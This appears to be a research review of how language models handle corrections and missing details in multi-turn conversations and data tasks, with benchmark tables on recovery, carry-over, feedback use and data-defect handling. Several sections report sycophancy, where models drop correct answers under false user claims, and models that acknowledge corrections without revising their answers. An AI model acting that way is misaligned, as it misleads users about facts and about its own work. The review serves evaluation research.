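| Model | Original instruction | Pieces in one message | Separate messages | Recap at the end | Recap in every message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
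| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

Measured from the score in separate messages, the final recap recovered 44% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 52% for GPT-4o. The running recap recovered 31% and 18%, respectively. The final recap is hard to use in practice because an application can't identify the user's last message in advance.

The figures for GPT-4o also help to explain its 33.9-point loss. About 2 points came from the rewording. A recap recovered 17.5, which suggests that the model had trouble combining facts from different messages. The remaining 14.3 points are the difference between receiving all the pieces in a first message and receiving them at the end of a long conversation. The model had every fact in both cases, so something in the earlier conversation must have caused the difference.

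Laban and colleagues advise users to start a new conversation when the current one goes wrong. The user can first ask the model to summarize all the requirements, then paste the summary into the new conversation. This gets rid of the earlier answers, but the user has to notice that something is wrong, and should check that the model hasn't added its own assumptions to the summary.

### Results for newer models

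Newer models still lose accuracy, though probably less. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (February 2026), Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, though some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) used much the same tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100 when the facts came in separate messages, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, GPT-4o 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 21.1 and Qwen3-14B 22.4. Grok 4.5 scored highest with complete instructions but did not have the smallest loss. GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5 now have successors.

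The losses in the two studies aren't directly comparable, even for GPT-4o, which both tested. GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the original study, averaged over the six tasks, but Li and colleagues used a temperature of 0 and marked only the last answer, among other differences. In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Luna lost about 6 points less than GPT-4o, a modest improvement over a model from 2024.

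Training can reduce the loss much further. *Found in Conversation* (2026) measures recovery as the share of a gap that training closes. The gap is between the untrained model's score when the pieces of a problem arrive in separate messages and the full score when they arrive in one message. On the split maths problems, training closed 75–100% of this gap. It also made the smallest model less accurate on ordinary single-message problems. A tester should check for that drop, because otherwise the model can seem to have simply improved.

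### Traces of a rejected reading

Even when a model uses a correction, its answer can still reflect its first reading of the request. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, describes a user who asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review". The model takes this to mean a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who need to know why a product launch failed. The model adds the causes of the failure but keeps the upbeat tone of a presentation to the board.

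Lin and colleagues wrote short conversations about writing, planning and coding, mostly with the help of a language model. In each conversation, one message was ambiguous and another made clear what the user wanted. They presented the same facts in different orders to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were already old by September 2026. The table gives the percentage of successful answers.

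| Model | Full information at once | Clear version first | Ambiguous version first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.2 | 50.0 | 42.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3 | 55.4 | 45.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 11.4 points when the ambiguous version came first. It lost 4.2 of these even when the clear version came first, so the order accounts for the other 7.2. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the order accounts for 9.7 of the 16.6 points lost. Both models also failed many tasks with full information, for reasons unrelated to late corrections.

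The preferred explanation is premature commitment, in which the model settles on one reading before it has grounds to, then adds the clarification to that reading instead of dropping it. The order effect fits this account but doesn't prove it. Laban and colleagues found that models give too much weight to the first and last messages of a conversation, which would make them do worse with an ambiguous first message even if they had never settled on a reading. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out such effects.

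They also had a judge model score each answer for carry-over, with a higher score meaning more carry-over. The next table compares the three kinds of task. Its last two columns come from a separate experiment that measured how often the models acknowledged a correction in words and how often they changed their answer to reflect it.

| Task | Success (%) | Carry-over score | Acknowledged (%) | Revised (%) |
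|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 69.3 | 0.125 | 84.0 | 94.3 |
| Planning | 37.5 | 0.141 | 96.4 | 93.3 |
| Coding | 24.4 | 0.256 | 93.5 | 86.4 |

Carry-over was about twice as high in coding as in writing. A wrong assumption about a program can affect its inputs, data structures and order of steps, so changing one line may not remove it. But the coding tasks may simply have been harder. In the experiment on order, carry-over did not rise consistently for both models when the ambiguous version came first, so the judge may also have counted features unrelated to the first reading.

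Acknowledging a correction was a poor sign that a model had revised its answer. In coding, the models acknowledged 93.5% of corrections and revised 86.4% of answers, so in at least 7.1% of cases they acknowledged the correction without revising the answer. In writing, they revised at least 10.3% of answers without mentioning the correction. A tester who counts phrases like "Thanks for clarifying" as recovery would therefore include some answers that weren't revised and miss some that were.

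Summarising the conversation raised success from 43.2% to 48.7%, but it also raised carry-over from 0.177 to 0.228. In a separate check, 62.5% of summaries presented an open question as settled. For example, a summary might say "memo for the board" without noting that this was only the model's guess.

In a small further test, Lin and colleagues told the model to discard its earlier assumptions and start again from the clarified request. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and measured carry-over fell to zero. The percentages are consistent with 7 and 11 successes out of 40, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The model still failed 72.5% of the tasks with no measured carry-over, so carry-over can't have been the main reason for failure in this test.

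The evidence is also limited because both models come from one family, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was the judge, so it graded its own answers. It showed no obvious bias towards them, since it gave Gemini 2.5 Flash higher success rates, but it may still miss kinds of carry-over that both models tend to produce.

Questions about tables allow a stricter check. Suppose a user wants the present value of two payments of $10,000, due in one and two years, and corrects the discount rate from 2.9% to 2.1%. The right answer is $19,387, and the unrevised answer is $19,162. A model that corrects the rate for the first payment but not the second gets $19,239. A program can calculate such mixed answers in advance and look for them without a judge model.

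### The effect of the model's own earlier answers

Carry-over could come from the model's own earlier replies, which a chat model normally receives along with the user's messages. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. A user asked for code using a method called UMAP and later asked for another method, t-SNE, instead. The model kept a setting from the UMAP code, which caused a bug. When it wasn't shown its earlier reply, it wrote correct code.

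The same researchers ran the split maths problems again with every earlier reply replaced by a short placeholder. Accuracy partly recovered. In some of the original runs that failed, the model had invented a detail in an early reply and used it until the end.

They also looked at 729 replies by GPT-5.2 in 150 real conversations. A judge model classified 14.3% of them as distorted by earlier replies, most often because GPT-5.2 kept following an old assumption or task after the user had changed it. For the 96 cases with the three most common kinds of distortion, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and generated new replies. The judge model detected no distortion in any of the new replies.

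This shows that length alone wasn't the cause, but it is weaker evidence than a perfect result suggests. The judge looks for traces of an earlier reply, so it is unlikely to find any once that reply has been removed. Some of the 96 errors might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered the original conversation again.

To measure how the model's earlier replies affected its final score, Li and colleagues replayed the user's messages from 2,973 split conversations, replaced each of those replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write a new final answer. The average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7. Splitting the instructions had lowered the five models' scores by an average of 18.6 points, so removing their own replies recovered only about 15% of the loss. Padding the placeholder to the length of the original replies made almost no difference in a smaller comparison, so the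 gain didn't come from a shorter conversation.

The small average combines large effects in opposite directions. Scores rose by 22.3 points for calls to software tools but fell by 13.3 for code, perhaps because earlier drafts of a program contain work that the model can reuse. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 14.9 points overall.

The same results show that a recovery rate can mislead by itself. On the right-or-wrong tasks, removing the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, a recovery rate of 51%, but it also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. The net gain was only 108 correct answers in 1,924 conversations, or 5.6 percentage points.

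Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the complete version. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement improved the result, although most replacements changed nothing. Some of the improvements were probably luck, because each conversation had about six replies to try replacing. When the researchers repeated 60 of the most influential replacements, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

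A model's earlier text therefore contributes to failed recovery, but deleting all of it is a crude remedy. Most of the average loss remained after the text was removed, so it can't be the only cause. Some of the remaining loss may come from facts being scattered across the conversation, which would fit GPT-4o's gain from a recap.

### Failure to use feedback

Models might also be bad at using corrections in general. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Feedback Friction* with feedback that was as good as they could make it. A model answered a question, and if the answer was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini explained the error. GPT-4.1 mini had the correct answer and, where available, the full solution, but a filter masked the final answer in its feedback. The model being tested could then try again up to ten times.

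The tested models were Claude 3.7, with and without extended reasoning, and three Llama models. All improved, mostly in the first two to four rounds, and then levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the good feedback. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best models stayed 15–25% below that level.

Jiang and colleagues used another model to classify Claude 3.7's remaining errors. That model attributed 63–100% of them, depending on the test, to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to bad feedback. Its labels matched human labels on 96% of a sample.

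These results are weaker evidence about missing details than they seem. A user who writes "I meant 2019" supplies a fact that the model can use immediately. Feedback on a competition problem may identify a faulty step but leave the model to find a better one, so a model that lacks the skill to do so would look as if it were resisting the feedback. Still, the content of the feedback clearly helped. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with it, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answers were wrong.

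Lack of skill explains only some of the failures. On multiple-choice questions, the models often went back to the same one or two options after feedback that those options were wrong. Accuracy improved when the researchers generated 25 answers at a time and discarded any that the model had already tried. This suggests that earlier answers made it harder for the models to reach the right one, as in the studies of conversations.

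Jiang and colleagues looked for other causes but found none. Models that were more confident in their first answer were no worse at correcting it, and neither familiar topics nor longer chains of reasoning made a consistent difference. Different models got stuck on different questions, so a few faulty questions probably don't explain the failures.

### Finding the misreading

If a conversation goes wrong because of one early misreading, the best remedy would be to remove that misreading and keep the rest. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a flight "not before 6 p.m." The assistant records this as a departure before 6 p.m., which excludes every flight the user would accept. When the user later rejects a suggestion, that shows something is wrong but not which of the assistant's readings to change.

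Their method, Loci, starts with a list of everything the user might want. It estimates how likely each option is, given the conversation and the rejected suggestion. The probability that a particular reading is wrong is then the total probability of the options it rules out:

$$c_i = \sum_{x \text{ excluded by reading } i} b(x)$$

Here *b*(*x*) is the estimated probability that the user wants option *x*. If flights after 6 p.m. have a combined probability of 0.7, the interpretation "before 6 p.m." has a 70% chance of being wrong. Loci drops an interpretation that is very likely wrong, asks the user about a doubtful one and keeps the others.

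Morosini and colleagues tested this on a game of 20 Questions, with Llama 3.1 8B as the assistant. They counted the extra questions, checks and wrong guesses the assistant needed after its first wrong guess. Loci needed 8.1 on average, compared with 20.2 for checking the most recent readings first and 41.8 for starting over.

Starting again takes longer in the game because the assistant loses the facts and has to ask for them again. Laban and colleagues' advice to start again concerns a different kind of restart, in which the user takes all the facts into the new conversation. In a further test on requests such as finding a hotel, one reliable question was usually enough to get a lost detail back, and restarting took only 3.2 steps, compared with 2.6 for Loci.

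Llama 3.1 8B was bad at finding its own misreadings. When the researchers asked it which readings to check, recovery took much longer than with Loci, which reduced the number of steps by 41%. Qwen3-8B, another small model, showed similar gains from Loci, but larger models may diagnose their own errors better. Loci also needs a complete list of what the user might want and assumes the user doesn't change their mind. That is realistic for a table with a few years in it, but much less so for a memo.

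## Telling correction from giving in to pressure

A model can get a high recovery rate by changing its answer whenever a user objects. If it gives the wrong discount rate for 2019 and the user correctly says the rate was 2.1%, it agrees, but it would also have agreed if the user had mistakenly said 2.5%. Researchers call this tendency to side with the user at the expense of accuracy *sycophancy*. To detect it, a test also needs conversations in which the model should keep its answer.

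### Six cases to test

The model's first answer can be right or wrong, and the follow-up can contain a true fact, a false fact or no fact. The next table shows the six combinations for the question "What was the discount rate for 2019?", where the data lists 2.9% for 2018 and 2.1% for 2019. It also shows how two imaginary models would score. The stubborn model never changes its answer. The compliant model accepts any figure the user gives, and switches to the other year's figure if the user gives none.

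| First answer | Follow-up | Reliable model | Stubborn model | Compliant model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1% (right) | "It was 2.1%." | Keeps 2.1% | Right | Right |
| 2.1% (right) | "It was 2.5%." | Keeps 2.1% and points to the data | Right | Wrong |
| 2.1% (right) | "Are you sure?" | Checks and keeps 2.1% | Right | Wrong |
| 2.9% (wrong) | "It was 2.1%." | Checks and changes to 2.1% | Wrong | Right |
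| 2.9% (wrong) | "It was 2.5%." | Rejects 2.5% and changes to 2.1% | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2.9% (wrong) | "Are you sure?" | Checks and changes to 2.1% | Wrong | Right |

Both imaginary models give the right final answer in three of the six cases. But a recovery test that included only cases where the model's first answer is wrong and the information it then receives is true would score the compliant model at 100% and the stubborn one at 0%.

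A fairer score is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects when given true information, minus the share of right answers that it abandons when given false information. Both imaginary models get zero, and a perfect model gets 100 points. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) measures a similar quality called correction selectivity. In tests of seven assistants, models that were willing to change their answers were not necessarily selective.

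The false fact has to be one the model can check. Users know best what they meant, so the model should accept "I meant 2018" even if the answer key expects 2019. If the 2019 cell is empty, the model can't check the user's figure, and the best it can do is use the figure and say that the user supplied it. If the question left out the year, the best reply to "Are you sure?" is to ask which year the user wants.

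### Challenges without the missing fact

Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, challenged five models on 2,511 answerable and 2,600 unanswerable maths problems. They continued each conversation in three separate ways, asking "Are you sure?", asking the same thing but naming the model's answer, or suggesting that the answer should be 36. They chose 36 because it is a plausible size but isn't the answer to any of the problems.

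Before any challenge, the five models, all now old, solved 85–98% of the answerable problems but recognised only 18–45% of the unanswerable ones. The table shows what happened to their answers on the answerable problems, with ranges across the three follow-ups.

| Model | Right answers kept (%) | Wrong answers corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2–99.5 | about 5–10 |
| Phi-4 | 97.0–99.7 | about 5–10 |
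| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0–98.3 | 11.8–23.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.1–92.2 | up to 62.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 70B | 56.6–69.1 | 62–70 |

GPT-4o was close to the stubborn model, keeping nearly all its right answers but also 72–73% of its wrong ones. The DeepSeek model corrected most of its wrong answers but had few to correct, since it had solved 95% of the problems at the start. Calculated from the rates in the table, its accuracy fell to about 62% on average, but the paper's appendix gives 37%. The correction rates for the better models are also based on few cases. Claude's percentages are consistent with a total of 51 wrong answers, of which it corrected between 6 and 12.

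On the unanswerable problems, a wrong answer was usually a number where the model should have said there was no solution. GPT-4o kept 73–77% of these answers. Claude corrected 34–46% of its wrong answers after the two neutral follow-ups, but only 13% when the user suggested 36. It answered 36 1,127 times on these problems, though it had kept 98% of its right answers on the answerable ones. The difference may arise because a model that has worked out a real solution can check a suggestion against it.

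The models often pointed out the gap in an unanswerable problem but gave a number anyway. Claude did this in 69.7% of its wrong answers to such problems, GPT-4o in 60.4%, the DeepSeek model in 53.3%, Mistral in 47.4% and Phi-4 in 42.2%. These figures are rough because they come from a simple classifier that was right 75% of the time. A user who reads the whole reply may spot the gap, but a program that uses only the final number will miss it.

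None of the follow-ups supplied the missing premise, so the study tests how models respond to a challenge and can't show whether they would use new information. Adding a fact would not have been enough to fix some of the problems. In one, Faye arranges her pencils and crayons in 16 rows with −6 crayons in each, so the user would have to replace a number.

### Follow-ups with true and false answers

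*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) comes close to covering all six cases. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5 7B answered 200 trivia questions, 119 of them correctly. Tran then continued the same conversations with different follow-ups.

| First answer | User states the true answer | User states a false answer | User says only that the answer seems wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (119) | 109 still right (92%) | 42 still right (35%) | 48 still right (40%) |
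| Wrong (81) | 57 now right (70%) | 1 now right (1%) | 12 now right (15%) |

The model's recovery rate was 70%, but it also gave up 65% of its right answers when the user stated a false one, so its selectivity is only about 6 points. Some of the ten right answers it lost after the user stated the true answer were probably marking errors, since Tran found that marking errors caused most such losses in a similar condition.

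When the user only asked the model to answer again, it corrected none of its 81 wrong answers, so the corrections depended on the user stating the answer. Recovery of this kind is easy because the model can copy the answer. If the user instead supplies "2019", the model still has to find the rate itself.

Tran also tried something closer to real evidence. For wrong answers that four models had kept when asked again, the follow-up contained one sentence from documents about the question. The models corrected 67–76% of these errors when the sentence contained the answer, but only 2–12% when it didn't. Sentences without the answer also made one model abandon up to 70% of its right answers. A test should therefore include some facts that are true but don't settle the question.

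A false argument can also mislead fairly recent models. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions and, after each correct answer, showed them a coherent argument for a wrong option. GPT-5.1 gave up 23.4% of its right answers, Qwen3.5-35B 17.5% and Llama 3.1 8B 97.3%. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 in the prompt that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session, it gave up 30.4%. They had switched off the models' reasoning modes, so the models may do better in ordinary use.

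### Self-correction without new information

Early studies found that models were bad at correcting themselves. In *Are You Sure?*, the 2023 study that introduced the FlipFlop experiment, challenging a model's answers made it less accurate. Other work from that year, which Tran summarises, found that models rarely improved their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reported that adding the word "Wait" reduced models' blind spots for errors by 89.3%. The word contains no information about the error, so the models must already have been able to correct many of their mistakes.

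Some early figures also combined good changes of answer with bad ones. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) reported sycophancy in 58.19% of cases across ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. *FIGS* (2026) points out that this total includes changes from wrong answers to right ones. One of SycEval's challenges, reprinted in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), demanded a concise answer, which may have left the models little room to check their work.

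*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) found that the length of the reply can reverse the result. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions, and the user then said, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B could write at most 96 tokens (word fragments), it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%. Switching at random to one of the other three options would correct only a third of wrong answers, so the model must have been doing more than giving in.

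Whether a challenge helps overall also depends on how many answers were right to begin with. If *a* is the model's first accuracy, *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* the share of right answers it abandons, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)\,c - a\,k$$

This is positive only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the threshold is 76%. Its accuracy before the challenge was 66%, which is below the threshold, so the challenge raised it by 5.7 points. If the model had started at 90% with the same two rates, it would have lost 7.9 points.

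The formula also qualifies a finding in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), which compared *k* with *c* in eight models. The ratio of *k* to *c* was 3.9 for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, about 1 for models with 7–8 billion, and 0.7 for one with 14 billion. The paper concludes that challenges stop doing net harm as models grow. But a model that is usually right has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct, so a challenge still lowers accuracy if the model started above 50% with a ratio of 1, or above 59% with a ratio of 0.7.

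### Newer models under pressure

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each challenge to a model's answer, they ran a control that removed the objection but still asked for a new answer. Models sometimes changed their answers even without an objection. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so up to 26% of the time on some arithmetic problems. Without the control, researchers would have attributed those changes to the user's objection.

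Of the six models that took the arithmetic test, two behaved in opposite ways. When the user mildly disputed an answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 65 points more often than right ones. It usually redid the calculation. The share of its replies with written calculations rose from 15% without a challenge to 70–91% after four of the six polite challenges, and 85–94% of those replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answers without any calculation. When the user stated the opposite answer as an opinion, it gave up right answers about 16 points more often than wrong ones.

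On 240 moral questions, Huang and Zhang found almost no relation between how often a model gave way to an opposing opinion and how often it gave way to a plain objection. Compared with the control, an opposing opinion raised the rate at which Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict by 25.5 points, while a mild objection raised it by only 4.0. For Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points. The rankings of models under the two kinds of challenge were more alike when the models had to answer yes or no. These questions had no answer key, so a change of verdict was not necessarily an error. But the results suggest that a test using only "Are you sure?" may not predict what a model does when the user states a false fact.

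*Geometric Parrots* (2026), which tested models on questions about images, also found that resisting pressure and correcting errors are distinct. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave way to false claims least often of the models tested, but it also corrected its own errors least often. Grok 4.6 gave way about as rarely and corrected its errors substantially more often.

### Side effects of training models to resist

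Training a model to keep its right answers can make it worse at using evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small open models to resist a user who suggested a wrong answer. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B gave up right answers 33 percentage points less often on a fact-checking dataset, but it also corrected wrong answers 54 points less often when given a passage with the evidence. Training the models both to resist pressure and to use evidence reduced the problem, but no model improved at both on all four datasets.

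The source of the evidence mattered even before this training. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 60.7% of its wrong answers when the passage came as a reference note, but 53.9% when the user presented the same passage as their own view. For Qwen3-8B, the share fell from 53.7% to 40.0%. Users normally give corrections in their own words, so a test that supplies the missing detail as a reference note may overestimate recovery.

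Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, explain this trade-off by arguing that a model gives in to false claims because a generally useful process, revising answers in light of new information, gives too much weight to what the user says. In their experiments, the internal components that supported deference to the user also mattered when models updated their answers for other reasons. Weakening those components to reduce sycophancy could therefore weaken recovery too, so anyone who trains a model to resist pressure should then retest its recovery.

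## Tests with spreadsheets, databases and data files

When a request is complete but the data is not, the model has to inspect the data to notice the gap. With a large file, it often sees only a sample and writes code to process the rest. *PrepBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a column whose dates look uniform in the sample, although row 10,000 contains a date in another format. If the code crashes on that row, the model at least learns that something is wrong. If a cell is blank, the code may run normally and return a plausible number.

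### One blank cell

*RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a small table of taxi rides. The second ride was 8.2 miles long, but its distance is missing from the table.

| Ride | Distance (miles) | Fare |
|---|---|---|
| R001 | 5.3 | $18.50 |
| R002 | | $25.00 |
| R003 | 7.0 | $28.75 |

The next table compares the true answers to three questions with the answers from code that skips the blank or treats it as zero.

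| Question | True answer | Blank skipped | Blank treated as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total distance | 20.5 miles | 12.3 miles | 12.3 miles |
| Average distance | 6.83 miles | 6.15 miles | 4.10 miles |
| Total fares divided by total distance | $3.52 | $5.87 | $5.87 |

Common data software skips blanks by default, without an error message. The fare per mile is furthest off because the calculation includes the second ride's fare but not its distance. Someone who knows local taxi prices might question $5.87 per mile, but few people would notice anything wrong with an average distance of 6.15 miles.

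The model could prevent all these errors by asking, "Ride R002 has no distance. Do you know it, or should I leave that ride out?" This question also works if the user doesn't know the distance, whereas "How long was ride R002?" gives that user no other option.

Users are much less likely to correct the model when data is missing than when their question was vague. A user who meant 2019 but didn't say so still knows which year they meant, but one who asks about taxi rides probably assumes that the table is complete and has no reason to object if the model doesn't mention the blank. A simulated user that notices every wrong answer, like Poelitz and McKenna's, is therefore especially unrealistic for gaps in data.

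A model can fill in some blanks without asking. If a table is missing a patient's body mass index but lists their height and weight, the model can calculate it. A test needs some blanks like this and some that the model has to ask about, so that a model can't do well by asking about every empty cell.

### Finding a defect and dealing with it

RADAR tests whether models notice defects in tables and work around them. Data science experts collected clean tables and wrote programs that insert five kinds of defect: missing values, obviously bad values such as −1, implausible outliers, inconsistent formats, and contradictions such as a ride that ends before it starts. Each program alters at most 10% of the rows. Ignoring the defect makes the required calculation wrong or impossible. The benchmark has 53 tasks in 2,980 versions. OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model that could run code, answered every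 question about the clean tables correctly but only 41% of those about the defective tables.

That fall may occur because a model overlooks a defect, or because it finds the defect but handles it badly. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, October 2026) separated these two causes. Human reviewers examined 154 of the defective tables and identified the cells that were wrong and relevant to the question. For each affected row, they decided whether the rest of the table supported a correction or the row should be left out of the calculation.

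To measure discovery, the researchers gave three models 60 of the tables and asked them to list every row that might contain a relevant defect. To measure handling, they gave the models all 154 tables in three forms: unchanged, with every relevant defect marked, and with the reviewers' repairs already made. The next table gives the results in percent for models that could run Python code.

| Model | Found all relevant defects | Right answer, original table | Right answer, defects marked | Right answer, defects repaired |
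|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 73.0 | 46.8 | 56.5 | 98.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 42.4 | 25.3 | 33.8 | 92.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.4 | 47.4 | 58.4 | 97.4 |

The models could do the calculations, since they were right at least 93% of the time when given a repaired table. Marking the defects raised accuracy by only 8–11 points, and even that gain is statistically uncertain. Repairing them added another 39–59 points, so most of the difficulty came after the model knew where the defects were. The markers may explain part of this gap, because the researchers put a text label around each bad value, which turns a column of numbers into a mixture of numbers and text that code has to clean up first.

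MiniMax-M2.5's discovery rate counts about 23% of its lists as finding nothing because their format was invalid. When the model read the tables without running code, it found all the relevant defects 56.7% of the time.

Without code, the location of the defects also affected how often models found them. GPT-5 Mini found all of them in 43.9% of tables when the affected rows were near the top and 60.6% when they were near the bottom. Scattered defects were harder to find than neighbouring ones. In a separate experiment with three blank cells in each of 41 tables, Qwen-Turbo found all three 80.5% of the time when the affected rows were together and 48.0% when they were far apart. Tests that always put the blanks in neighbouring rows will therefore overstate how well a model finds missing data.

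Zhang and colleagues improved discovery by showing Qwen Plus each table five times, with the rows in a different order each time. It found all the relevant defects in 78.7% of tables, compared with 58.9% when the row order stayed the same all five times. But this measure has the same weakness as asking recall, because a model that listed every row would score 100%. Qwen Plus flagged at least one row in 10 of the 13 reviewed tables that had no relevant defect. If it had asked the user about each flagged row, many of its questions would have been unnecessary.

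Even with detailed instructions on how to repair defects, models often gave wrong answers for tables in which they had found every defect. The error rate on such tables was 35% for Qwen Plus, 51% for MiniMax-M2.5 and 57% for GLM-4.5-Air.

Neither RADAR nor the later study lets a model ask the user anything. Each defect has one correct treatment, which is either to correct the value or to leave out the row. In the taxi table, the model has to leave out the second ride, although a real user might have the receipt.

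### Questions about unclear requests

PrepBench does let models ask. It has 306 tasks from a weekly series of data-preparation challenges, which involve cleaning, combining or reshaping tables. The gaps are in the request, but a model often has to look at the data to notice them. In one illustration, the user wants the average conference fee for each quarter and track, but one attendee is listed twice, with a fee of $200 and then, two days later, $250. The average for the research track in the first quarter is $250 if the model keeps only the later record and $225 if it keeps both.

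A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, plays the user. It has a list of the ambiguities in each request and how to resolve them, along with code that produces the correct result. It refuses general requests from the tested model, such as a request for the finished table. The tested model can ask up to 2.5 questions per listed ambiguity, rounded up, before it writes its code. A program then compares the resulting table with the correct one.

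The next table shows the percentage of correct results for five of the ten models tested, all of which have since been superseded. The figures in the second and fifth columns are approximate because they are calculated from rounded gains.

| Model | Could not ask | Could ask | Clear request | Recovered share of the loss | F1 for questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 30 | 54.9 | 85.3 | 45 | 51.4 |
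| Gemini 3 Flash | 25 | 53.3 | 74.8 | 57 | 51.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24 | 52.0 | 70.3 | 60 | 51.3 |
| DevStral 2 | 13 | 33.3 | 44.1 | 65 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 16.7 | 39.5 | 15 | 44.6 |

GPT-5.1-Codex had the most correct results but recovered less than half of what it lost to unclear requests. DevStral 2 recovered a larger share than the other four models, but it used more than 95% of its allowed questions, while GPT-5.1-Codex used about 60%.

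The F1 in the last column scores individual questions, unlike the F1 for the decision to ask. Precision is the number of listed ambiguities resolved per question, and recall is the share of the list resolved. A model that resolved the whole list but asked every question it was allowed would have a precision of 0.4 and an F1 of about 57%, so the best scores are better than they look. F1 is also a poor guide to the final result. GPT-4o had a slightly higher F1 than DevStral 2 but gained only 4 points from asking, while DevStral 2 gained 20. GPT-4o may have been worse at using the replies or asked about less important details.

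PrepBench deliberately excludes missing values that nobody could determine from the tables and the request. About 37% of its tasks contain irregular data, such as several date formats in one column, but models are expected to scan the whole file and write code that handles the variations. Scanning first raised GPT-5.1-Codex's accuracy on clear requests by 10 points but lowered GPT-4o's by 5. Models ask all their questions before writing code, and the simulated user never reacts to the result, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether models can correct a wrong answer.

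### Questions during data analysis

*Interactive Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis* (Dutta, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) introduces ConDABench, which comes closer to testing questions about gaps in the data. It has 1,420 tasks based on published articles and the data behind them. One task asks how the ratings of low-budget horror films relate to their budgets, without defining "low-budget". Some films also have missing values in the data. In a sample conversation, the model asks whether to ignore these values or fill them in, and then asks for the budget limit.

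GPT-4o plays the user. It has the request, the data and a program that produces the published result, but not the result itself. Another language model wrote the program by trying different choices until the output matched the article. For the horror films, the program sets the limit at $1 million, so the simulated user gives that figure. The replies are therefore consistent with the answer key, but the article's author may have used a different limit and cleaned the data differently. The simulated user can also answer technical questions about data cleaning that many real users couldn't.

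GPT-4o also judges whether the final answer is correct and rates the quality of the conversation. Asking for clarification is only one of six criteria for quality, so a high rating doesn't show that a model asks when it should. OpenAI's o3 had the most correct answers, 81%, but only 54% on the 103 tasks that had taken the most attempts to reconstruct. A model can get more answers correct and still have fewer good conversations. With one kind of agent software, GPT-4.1 mini answered 72% of the tasks correctly, and 35% of its conversations were rated good. With another, it answered 64% correctly, and 88% of its conversations were rated good.

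Dutta and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's score rose from 59% to 66% when Qwen3-32B, rather than GPT-4o itself, marked its answers.

ConDABench can't measure recovery because the conversation ends as soon as the model gives a final answer, even a wrong one. It also has no versions of the tasks with the budget limit and other choices written into the request, so a low score could come from poor questions or poor analysis.

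### Corrections without questions

*CITBench* (Nan, Gu and colleagues, August 2026) measures how well models act on corrections, but not whether they ask for missing information. Its 1,296 tasks involve matching, cleaning, extending and transforming tables. In the conversational version, a scripted user gives instructions over several messages. Some instructions are vague or wrong, and the user fixes them in the next message without being asked. The researchers based the script on a study of ten people, one of whom wrote, "Convert ages into 3 groups... wait, I mean 4."

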